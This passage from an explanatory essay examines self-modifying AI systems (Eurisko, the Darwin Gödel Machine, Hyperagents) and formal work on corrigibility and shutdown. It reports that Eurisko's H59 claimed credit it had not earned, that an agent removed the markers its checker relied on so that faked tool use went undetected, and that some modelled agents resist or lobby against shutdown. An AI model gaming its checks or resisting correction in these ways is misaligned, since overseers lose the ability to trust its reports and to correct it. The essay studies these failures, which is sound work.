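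Lenat's best example of self-repair concerns a heuristic called H12. H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. Its quick preliminary test had several conditions joined by "and", and Eurisko made a copy that used "or" instead. The copy passed the test much more often but was relevant no more often than H12. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The ban on replacing "and" with "or" became permanent, as did a variant of one of the others.

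Eurisko corrected a defect in its own method by removing a bad rule and changing how it would make rules in future. Lenat had supplied the standard it used, which counted things like wasted computing time and fruitful modifications.

Lenat stored Eurisko's main control loop as ordinary concepts so that the program could rewrite it, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". Eurisko's changes to its heuristics were also usually useless while each heuristic consisted of long blocks of code. The changes began to work after Lenat divided the code among many specialised slots, which cut the average block from 60 lines to 3. A small change to a short piece of code with a known purpose is much more likely to make sense.

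He also intervened after every twelve hours or so of running time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He thought Eurisko would have corrected some of the errors he caught, but only after wasting a lot of time.

### Winning by the rules

Eurisko's best-known success was in the Traveller war game, where each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. It won the national tournament in 1981, and Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. Many of its ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

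Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so by his standard the loopholes were good discoveries. If a navy had used the same simulator to design real ships, it would have got the same fleet, and more simulated battles would not have revealed the problem. The organisers disliked the result and changed the rules for 1982, but Eurisko won again with a different fleet.

### The rule that took the credit

One of Eurisko's first new heuristics, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat examined it and at first couldn't see what made it so good. He eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

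Eurisko could delete the faulty copy of H12 because that copy's records showed poor results. H59's records, however, were excellent, and they improved whenever another heuristic did something useful. Eurisko could in principle have invented a heuristic that checked claims of credit, but it would have judged that heuristic by the same unreliable records. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he added there. He finally added a small amount of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. This correction came from outside the program and worked by limiting the program's ability to change itself.

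### The rule that condemned machine-made rules

During what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to select it as one of the first to eliminate.

Lenat rightly called this lucky. If the program had gone through this heuristic and twenty other machine-made ones in random order, it would have deleted ten of the others first, on average. If Lenat had typed in the same heuristic by hand, it would not have applied to itself and could have deleted every heuristic the program had made. The heuristic was false, since Eurisko had made some useful heuristics, but that played no part in its removal.

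### A coding agent that edits itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern system built on the same general plan. The system starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can edit this code, but the model's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues thought it impossible in practice to prove that most changes would help. Even a useful-sounding testing tool, for instance, might confuse the model. They therefore tested each changed agent on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with an automatic score.

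An outer program keeps an archive of agents, at first containing only the original, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The outer program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
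5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is partly random, but a high score and few working children both make an agent more likely to be chosen. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves a fifth and has no children gets about 0.047, so the weaker agent is nearly half as likely to become the next parent. These random choices, like the language model's, count as further input in the same way as Turing's die.

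The original agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Later agents could replace a single piece of text, make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best attempt. After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in Python, up from the original agent's 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

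Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot figures below come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, unmodified | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
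| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the third version, the agents improve but the agent that modifies them does not. This version still achieved 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement on SWE-bench, so most of the gain did not require a better modifier. The archive mattered more, because without it one harmful change weakens the agent that has to make the next change. Only 51.3% of the full system's new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, but the system could go back to an older agent. The archive works rather like the spare copy of the rules in Dijkstra's ring, except that it keeps all the copies and the sound one doesn't have to be identified in advance.

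Some improvements carried over to other models and tasks. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the same model in the original agent. They concluded that the improvements were general, but their Polyglot results support this less. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly better than the original agent's 32.0%. Much of what the system had repaired on Polyglot may have been a poor fit between the code and o3-mini.

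### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool's name and results as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To measure this, they had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever the model actually used a tool. A checking program then searched the model's own text for these markers, since finding them there would show that the model was imitating a tool. An agent that showed no imitation and used tools throughout would score the maximum of 2. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried methods such as deleting invented results from the model's text.

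Another agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The checker could no longer detect imitations, but the model could still invent results. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without solving the problem the score was supposed to measure.

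The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents during self-modification because they had found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. But the checker relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, so the agent could defeat it without seeing or changing it. Eurisko's H59 had likewise raised its worth by changing the list of discoverers. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this kind of tampering.

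Nothing in the outer program favoured the honest agent, which had the lower score. The researchers recognised the cheating because they knew what the score was for and could read the code. The formula they used to choose parents in the main experiments excludes any agent with a perfect score, since it apparently has nothing left to improve. A faked perfect score would therefore also protect the cheating code from further changes.

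Cheating was possible in the main experiments too, because the model that proposed improvements saw the benchmark's private tests and could have suggested building in the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. Memorised answers also wouldn't explain why the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice as much as the original agent. The researchers suggested that future systems include a part they can't modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest, similar to what Lenat had to resort to more than forty years earlier.

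### Rewriting the improvement procedure

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its tools, but not the procedure that reads its failures and decides what to improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems that change other parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure for a whole clade, which is an agent together with its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its tools while working on a task.

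Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, went further and made the improvement procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that modifies the whole program, including itself. Their system kept the earlier system's archive but replaced its fixed instructions with this second part. The second part added, among other things, a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

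They tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions, the rules that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns. The figures are medians of five runs on tasks the system had not used to improve itself.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
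| Original part makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first zero is misleading, because the original agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and some of the improvement came from learning to do so. The difference between hyperagents and the system adapted by hand was not statistically significant. So the experiment shows that an editable improvement procedure can make up for the lack of adaptation by hand, but not that it beats a procedure people have adapted to the task.

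A further test measured the modifying part separately. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and had them produce agents for grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The evolved hyperagents did this much better than the original, whose median improvement after 50 rounds was zero. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which distinguishes improving an agent from improving the method that improves it, sets a stricter test for recursive gains, in which each inherited revision of the method has to make later improvement better. The olympiad result shows that the method had improved in a way that was useful elsewhere. It doesn't show improvement speeding up from one revision to the next, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it does.

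### What stayed out of reach

Each system left some of the judging to people or to code it couldn't change.

| System | Could rewrite | Could not rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Heuristics, kinds of slot, control code | The tournament's rules, Lenat's own judgments and, after H59, the protected code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's instructions, tools and way of working | Language models, benchmark tasks, scoring, choice of parents, archive |
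| Hyperagents | All of that and the improvement procedure | Language models, tasks, scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its evaluation as well. In preliminary trials, they let their system modify how parents are chosen, but they kept the evaluation fixed. If a program could edit its evaluation and kept whichever version of itself scored highest, it could choose a test that every version passes, like the chess robot's goal that gives every outcome a million points.

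The defects these programs repaired in themselves were in their methods. The copy of H12 wasted effort, the original coding agent had a clumsy editing tool, and the first hyperagent gave its answers in the wrong format. In each case a score from outside the faulty part exposed the problem. The fourth premise is therefore false of these programs' methods. Their builders did not have to foresee the repairs, unlike the builder of the homeostat, who had to supply every setting.

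The hyperagents also corrected some faulty objectives, though not their own. They wrote reward functions, which set the goal for a robot in training. Early reward functions often contained errors or taught the robot nothing useful. Later ones were better because the researchers' simulator measured how well the robot walked forward, and the system favoured agents that scored well. The best agents could then also write good reward functions for raising the robot's body as high as possible, a task the researchers kept for the final test. Writing a good reward function was a task for the hyperagents, and the standard for that task did not change.

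The decisions to accept or reject papers had no such independent measure of quality. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they were testing whether an agent could match the human decisions, not whether it wrote good reviews. If the conferences tended to reject sound papers on unfashionable subjects, an agent that learned to do the same would score higher, and the system would be more likely to select it as a parent.

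## The agent that is unsure of its own goal

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps a wrong goal because it judges every change by that goal. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by designing agents that must learn what their goal is. Such an agent aims at what its designers want and treats the goal in its program as a first guess. If the designers tell it the guess is wrong, it has learned something useful and has no reason to resist the correction.

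### A goal that refers to something outside

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) worked out an early version of this design, seven years before he wrote *Ghosts in the Machine*. He began with an AI whose goals are correct by definition. If its programmers try to remove a goal, the AI stops them, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot resists playing checkers.

Whether an AI reacts like this depends on how it represents its aim. "Friendliness" was Yudkowsky's word for behaviour that helps people and doesn't harm them, and he compared three ways in which an AI could aim at it:

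1. **Achieve whatever is stored under the heading "Friendliness".** The AI can then store something easier there and count that as success.
2. **Achieve the stored description,** such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes. The AI gains nothing by swapping the description for an easier one, but it also resists programmers who want to improve it.
3. **Achieve the thing outside the AI that the description is about.** The description may be wrong about this thing, as a map may be wrong about a town.

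He called the last of these external reference semantics. A navigation unit built this way would treat "least time" as its best guess at what the van's owners mean by a good route. If a manager typed that the street past the school was a bad route, the unit would have evidence about the owners' meaning that it could not get from any number of timed journeys.

The AI learns from such statements because it believes that they depend on the facts about Friendliness. In Yudkowsky's example, it starts out 90% sure that an action X is Friendly. If X is Friendly, it expects the programmers to say so 80% of the time and almost never to object. If X is not, it expects them to object 90% of the time and to approve by mistake 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 imagined cases, this gives:

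| What the programmers say | Cases where X is Friendly | Cases where it is not | Chance that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One objection is enough to overturn a belief the AI held with 90% confidence. The programmers' silence counts slightly in favour of X, because they are more likely to speak up when something is wrong.

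The AI also has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI will choose better plans if it learns more, so it loses something by cutting itself off from them. It doesn't have to know in advance what they would tell it. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI unsure which of two accounts of Friendliness is right has a 50% chance of choosing correctly by itself and a 90% chance if it asks, whichever account is true.

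An AI that accepts correction can still do harm if it acts before anyone can correct it. In one dialogue, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. It accepts his correction at once, but by then it has already converted the American Midwest. A later version asks before acting, because a ten-second delay does little harm if the plan is right and prevents a great deal if it is wrong.

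Yudkowsky wanted this design to overcome errors in an AI's goals, in the structure of its goal system and in the philosophy behind it. In one of his examples, programmers tell a traffic AI, one vehicle at a time, that each should travel at 40 miles an hour, but they type 39 for one vehicle. An AI that expects its instructions to have a common cause might suspect a typing error. But if the programmers had typed 40 every time and meant 30, the same reasoning would make it more confident of 40. Yudkowsky conceded that programmers probably had to get some of the content right for the AI to find the rest.

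He also warned that a number attached to a goal isn't a probability just because someone calls it one. If the number rises whenever somebody presses a button, the AI may pursue button presses.

Another difficulty is that a young AI believes its programmers know about Friendliness because they told it so. Yudkowsky thought this was circular, but not fatally so, because the programmers' statement can be true and the AI can test how reliable they are. If they claim 99% confidence in each of 100 statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI will treat their "99%" as 95%. This works for statements the AI can check for itself, such as those about traffic or the weather, but it can't check statements about Friendliness in the same way if the programmers are its only source.

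Alex_Altair's wiki summary of *Creating Friendly AI* describes a further layer, causal validity semantics, which should let an AI notice errors in the goal architecture itself. The AI regards its own code as the result of what its programmers were trying to do, so the code can be wrong where they failed. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the AI follows what a sane programmer would want, not simply whatever the programmer says. But the programmers have to give it a notion of sanity, and they could get that wrong too.

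### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states a similar idea mathematically. Its game is a small example of what researchers now call assistance games. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains that the human and the robot in such a game share a utility function, but only the human knows what it is.

The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, and it doesn't know U. It has three options:

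- **Act** without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
- **Switch itself off,** which is worth 0.
- **Defer,** which means announcing the plan and letting the person use the off switch. A rational person who knows U allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, deferring to a rational person is never the worse choice. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

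Suppose the robot gives U a 60% chance of being +10 and a 40% chance of being −10. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring is worth 6, because the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot leaves its off switch alone because it expects the person to use it well. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the robot off, whatever the value of the plan, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act.

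Even if the person chooses wrongly 5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, which is still much better than 2. But suppose the robot's builders have wrongly given it 99% confidence that U is +10.

| Robot's confidence in +10 | Person's error rate | Act | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

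In the last row the robot stops deferring because, by its own estimate, acting gains it 0.4. If the true chance is still 60%, acting brings 2 on average and deferring would have brought 5.5, so the robot loses 3.5 by acting.

These figures follow a simple rule. If the robot's confidence is p and the person's error rate is e, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better when 1 − p is greater than e, that is, when the robot thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. The rule changes if a bad plan does more harm than a good one does good. With −100 in place of −10, even the robot that is 99% confident would defer, because acting is worth 8.9 and deferring about 9.4. But this result depends on the robot's builders having got the size of the harm right.

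Sometimes a robot should refuse to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and point out that it shouldn't show the child an off switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether the fact that such agents may ignore a mistaken shutdown command is a feature or a bug. It can be either, because the robot makes the same calculation whether or not its confidence is justified.

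Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over its best alternative is then

σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S measures how strongly the person's decision depends on U, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours deferring as long as the person responds to the real value of the plan. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

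If builders guard against overconfidence by making the robot as unsure as possible, it will have no idea what people want and won't know which plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more plans to choose from. So the builders need to give it the right amount of doubt, and the robot can't tell from its own calculation whether they have.

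### What the agent takes for granted

The robot in the game is unsure about U, but it takes for granted which values U might have and how the person's decisions depend on them. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what happens when builders get such assumptions wrong.

In his example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 or −50, with equal chances, depending on a fact that only the person knows. The person recommends one of the two actions. In one system out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the system values the bad case at +54 instead of −50. It is still unsure which case it is in, but 2 and 54 are both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. Such systems lose 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even with perfect advice, the average over all systems is about −1.

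An ordinary off switch doesn't help, since the faulty system assigns shutting down a value of 0. Carey compared this with a system hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can then recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the place where the command works if it can. Other designs are meant to make an agent accept correction without relying on doubt about its goal.

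More uncertainty would have repaired this particular error. Suppose the faulty system had given the correct sign a 10% chance and had assumed that people recommend the wrong action about once in 200 times. One recommendation of the safe action would then have raised the probability that the risky one was harmful from 5% to about 91%, and the system would have followed the advice. But Carey's faulty system gives the correct sign zero probability, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes's rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence.

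That suggests the system should rule nothing out. Carey replied that it would have to be unsure about everything that could possibly matter. Nobody can calculate exactly over all possible worlds and all possible values, so the builders would have to use shortcuts, and those would need to be free of serious mistakes too.

Testing the system's assumptions against people's behaviour doesn't always help. Carey considered a proposal in which a system obeys for a trial period, and afterwards acts on its own only if it has predicted people's choices accurately. A household robot might file "turn the heating off" and "turn the heating up" under the one label "adjust the heating", and always turn the heating up when it chooses that label itself. If its owner keeps asking it to turn the heating off during the trial, the robot predicts "adjust the heating" every time and passes with a perfect score.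 Afterwards it turns the heating up every day. If it had instead confused a request to shut down with something else, it would ignore that request for ever. Like the program that multiplied by 4, the robot passes because the test relies on the same assumption as the mistake.

The favourable theorems don't cover these cases. One shows that a system does no harm on average by departing from people's advice, but only if its beliefs about their goals are the ones the evidence supports. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together ensure a goal-learning agent respects shutdown requests. One is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, which no builder can guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a no-go result for agents that only maximise expected reward, in a setting where some states that people consider catastrophic carry a positive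 reward.

The person's error rate is another assumption that someone has to supply. Suppose an owner allows a plan 95% of the time when it has one effect and stops it 95% of the time when it has the opposite effect. The owner may want the first effect and choose wrongly 5% of the time, or want the second and choose wrongly 95% of the time. The robot can't tell which by watching, because the owner's behavior would be the same, so it needs to assume that people are right more often than wrong. If a programmer typed 95% instead of 5% for the error rate, a robot that was 60% confident in its plan would become 97% confident in it when someone pressed the off switch.

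### Once the agent has learned all it can

Even an agent that starts with the right amount of doubt loses that doubt as it learns. In the off-switch example, with a 5% error rate, one approval raises the robot's confidence in a plan from 60% to 97%. If the same plan comes up again, acting is worth 9.3 and asking is worth 9.2, so the robot no longer asks.

This does no harm if the agent has learned the right goal. But if its rule for learning goals is wrong, it may learn all it can, settle on the wrong goal and have no further reason to defer. Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors.

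In the essay's deliberately silly example, an AI has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI drops the first theory and considers what to do next. Suppose it scores outcomes out of 100 and thinks that people left to themselves would get 60, whichever remaining theory is true.

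| Choice | If people want red paperclips | If people want yellow staples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make red paperclips | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Let the programmer switch it off | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Resist, find out which they want, then make it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the last row, the AI would let the programmer switch it off. With it, the AI resists from the start because it can foresee that it will know more later. It then finds out that people prefer red to yellow and fills the universe with red paperclips. People want neither paperclips nor staples on that scale, but this isn't one of its theories. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same weakness in their model, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

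Yudkowsky wrote that the AI will stop exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. It will then do whatever scores best on average over the theories that are left.

One might object that people who switch off an AI usually mean to build a better one, so they could get far more than 60. This makes switching off more attractive to an AI that has roughly the right idea of what people want. But the AI in the example would expect a better version to make no paperclips or staples, so it would put the figure near zero.

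Russell replied that the example works only because the builders gave every sensible goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. Even if they had ruled out the exact goal, he added, the AI might settle on a similar one that gave people 99.9% of the value, and people would probably still do much better than without the AI. That is true if the 99.9% measures what people get, but a goal can be close to the right one in its wording and give them almost nothing, as Hibbard's critics feared with smiles and happiness. Yudkowsky expected this failure from every learning rule that anyone could currently state.

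Russell also pointed out that resisting in order to keep watching people is itself an action. An AI that wasn't sure people would allow it should ask them about that too, and if the watching were certain to be harmless, nobody would have reason to object. This answer works for an AI that still has a lot to learn. By the rule from the off-switch game, it fails once the AI thinks people are more likely than it is to be wrong about the matter.

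Other defenders of goal uncertainty have argued that fully updated deference is not a strong objection, because it isn't a separate problem. Suppose the right goal is among the AI's theories and its beliefs are accurate. If it then refuses to shut down, shutting down would have been worse for people. If the refusal is a mistake, it comes from a mistaken belief, and more capable systems should have fewer mistaken beliefs. These defenders are more worried that competition will favour systems that act forcefully over systems that judge their own uncertainty well.

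The problem does require a faulty assumption somewhere, but more capability doesn't always remove that assumption, since whether a belief about goals counts as mistaken depends partly on the rule that links goals to evidence. An AI could start by treating every goal that a computer can represent as possible, but it would still need to know how likely each piece of human behaviour is under each goal. People's values can't be observed directly, so the AI's builders have to supply that link. If they supply a wrong one, a very capable AI may still apply it without error.

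Another reply is that the objection is correct but may not matter for a long time. Uncertainty alone does not keep an AI correctable after it has taken in all the evidence, so the learning procedure must still give the right answer when data are unlimited. Many researchers wanted correctable AI so that they would not have to solve that problem first. But if the AI will take a long time to learn everything, a moderately good procedure might serve while people work on a better one. This seems reasonable for an agent's goals as a whole. On a narrow question, though, the agent may stop deferring very early, as the robot did after one approval, and its builders would need to replace the procedure before the agent became confident enough to resist.

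### Getting the learning rule right

In the 2022 exchange, Russell also rejected the complaint that goal learning merely moves the problem up a level. Someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in his head can still write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct, and everyone would count that as progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. A simpler rule gives its builders fewer chances to make a mistake.

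However, anyone can check a square root by squaring it, while it is much less clear what a rule for learning goals should be checked against. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out that people don't really have utility functions. Its writer had spent the day frowning as he wrote and deleted drafts, and he asks whether this reveals a preference for deleting drafts. People also want things without wanting the consequences, and on a bad day they may wish for what they would normally reject. Someone has to decide how the AI should treat such actions and wishes.

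Uncertainty turns some defects in the agent's objective into mistaken beliefs, which the van's unit can correct after one remark about the school. The remark comes from outside, so the repair is partly external correction, but the unit was built to be able to use it. This is the first design so far in which the machine itself gives up a wrong goal because its designers wanted something else.

An agent that is unsure of its own goal still has a fixed design in the rule that determines what counts as evidence about that goal. The agent judges a new rule by the old one, so it protects the old rule as a realistic agent protects its utility function. Yudkowsky wrote that if the builders left out one line of the rule, the resulting AI would not let them add it later.

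The builders could make the agent unsure of the rule as well. Suppose a shopping assistant is unsure whether to judge its owner's wishes by what he buys or by what he says. He has bought cigarettes every day for three years, and today he asks it to stop ordering them. If the assistant asks him which rule is right, he will tell it to go by what he says. The assistant can't tell how much to trust that answer unless it already gives some weight to what he says, and its builders have to choose that weight.

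## The agent built to accept correction

Builders who can't be sure of their rule for learning goals can choose a more modest design, an agent that lets them switch it off or change it. They can then repair a wrong goal even if the agent never discovers it.

### What corrigibility asks for

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They listed at least four things it must do:

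- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers
- repair safety measures such as off switches when they break, or at least report the fault
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

The standard of correctness stays with the creators, so a corrigible agent would accept a misguided correction as readily as a good one.

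Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that has no reason to resist correction. They objected to the obvious approach, which is to penalise the agent for deception and for blocking the off switch. An agent with a wrong goal still gains by convincing its programmers that the goal is right, so it will search for ways to do this that the definition of "deception" fails to cover. They compared adding the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

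### Paying an agent to be indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore considered an AI that was indifferent to the detonation, and Soares and colleagues worked out a version for a shutdown button.

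In their model, the agent takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. U_N is its ordinary goal, which may be wrong, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. They combined the two like this:

if nobody presses the button: U = U_N

if somebody presses it: U = U_S + f(a)

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

E stands for the average the agent expects. The correction term f makes the two cases equally good on average.

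Suppose the chess robot expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, and U_S gives it 1 point for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. Without f, a press would lower its score by 999 points, so it would guard the button. With f = 1,000 − 1 = 999, it gets 1,000 points whether or not someone presses the button. Once someone has pressed it, f no longer changes. The robot then shuts down, because that gives it 1,000 points and carrying on gives it 999.

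A fixed bonus of 999 would be enough only while the robot expected 1,000 wins. If it expected 2,000, it would guard the button, and if it expected 100, it would try to get somebody to press it. The formula adjusts the bonus as the robot's expected wins change. Soares and colleagues proved that their agent won't give up any of its ordinary score just to change the chance that the button is pressed.

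They also found two serious failures. The first concerns machines that the agent builds. Suppose the chess robot builds a helper, and fitting it with a stop signal takes the time of one game. U_S gives −1,000,000 if the helper keeps running after a press.

| Helper | Games expected | U_S after a press | f | Total after a press | Total without a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop signal | 999 | 1 | 998 | 999 | 999 |
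| Without stop signal | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The robot leaves the signal out to win one more game, because the minus sign in front of U_S makes f cancel the whole penalty. The wiki article *utility indifference* reports that a closely related version is now thought to be flawed, and warns against ever putting a negative sign in front of a utility function.

The second failure is that the agent "manages the news". It acts as if the button won't be pressed, so it calculates its expected score only from the cases in which that is true. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 points for heads and none for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so it expects 10. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit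 itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people will press the button.

They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second failure, but they found the first harder to fix. They had also assumed that somebody could write down U_S, which is itself difficult. For example, a machine halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped at once, and might need days to take everything down safely.

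### Protecting the correction term

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, traced part of the first failure to the model Soares and colleagues used. It placed the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing could damage it, so the agent had no reason to protect any of it. Holtman put the function inside the world, and his agent protects it for the same reason Omohundro's chess robot does. Because the function includes the terms for being corrected, the agent protects those too, so a tendency that usually entrenches a wrong goal helps keep this agent correctable.

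Holtman's simulated agent runs a car factory and scores 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After six time steps, people decide that petrol cars do harm and press a button. From then on, each petrol car scores −2. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

Without a correction term, the agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any lobbying power. When the button is pressed, Holtman's term gives the agent points equal to what it could still have scored under the old rules minus what it can score under the new ones. If ten steps remain and later points count in full, the agent receives 200 − 100 = 100 points. With this term, the agent stopped lobbying at every level of power shown in his comparison. It built petrol cars until the button was pressed and electric cars afterwards.

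The agent still planned as if nobody would ever press the button. Although it had the exact time of the press, it improved the petrol line in the last step beforehand and never used the improvement. It also wouldn't give up a single car to save equipment that it needed only for electric cars.

Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points if the agent let its ability to work under the new rules fall below a minimum. The agent then protected the equipment and made sure it could stop a second petrol line it was building. But a line that made only petrol engines would not trigger the penalty, because the new rules count finished cars. Here Holtman relied on his expectation that an advanced agent will usually try to keep control of what it builds.

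His proof that the agent is corrigible assumes that one of its best available actions always leaves its reward function unchanged. It also assumes that neither the scores nor the rest of the world depends on which function the agent contains, although an improved version drops the assumption about the rest of the world.

He gave two examples of worlds where the first assumption fails. In one, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring. In the other, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. In the simulation, the agent refused four cars and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,006, but the penalty also makes the agent easy to blackmail, since anyone can demand cars by threatening to change the function.

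The builders also have to give the agent a reason not to tamper with the button. When disabling the button had the side effect of raising production by 1% for one step, the agent was willing to disable it.

### Having no preference about shutdown

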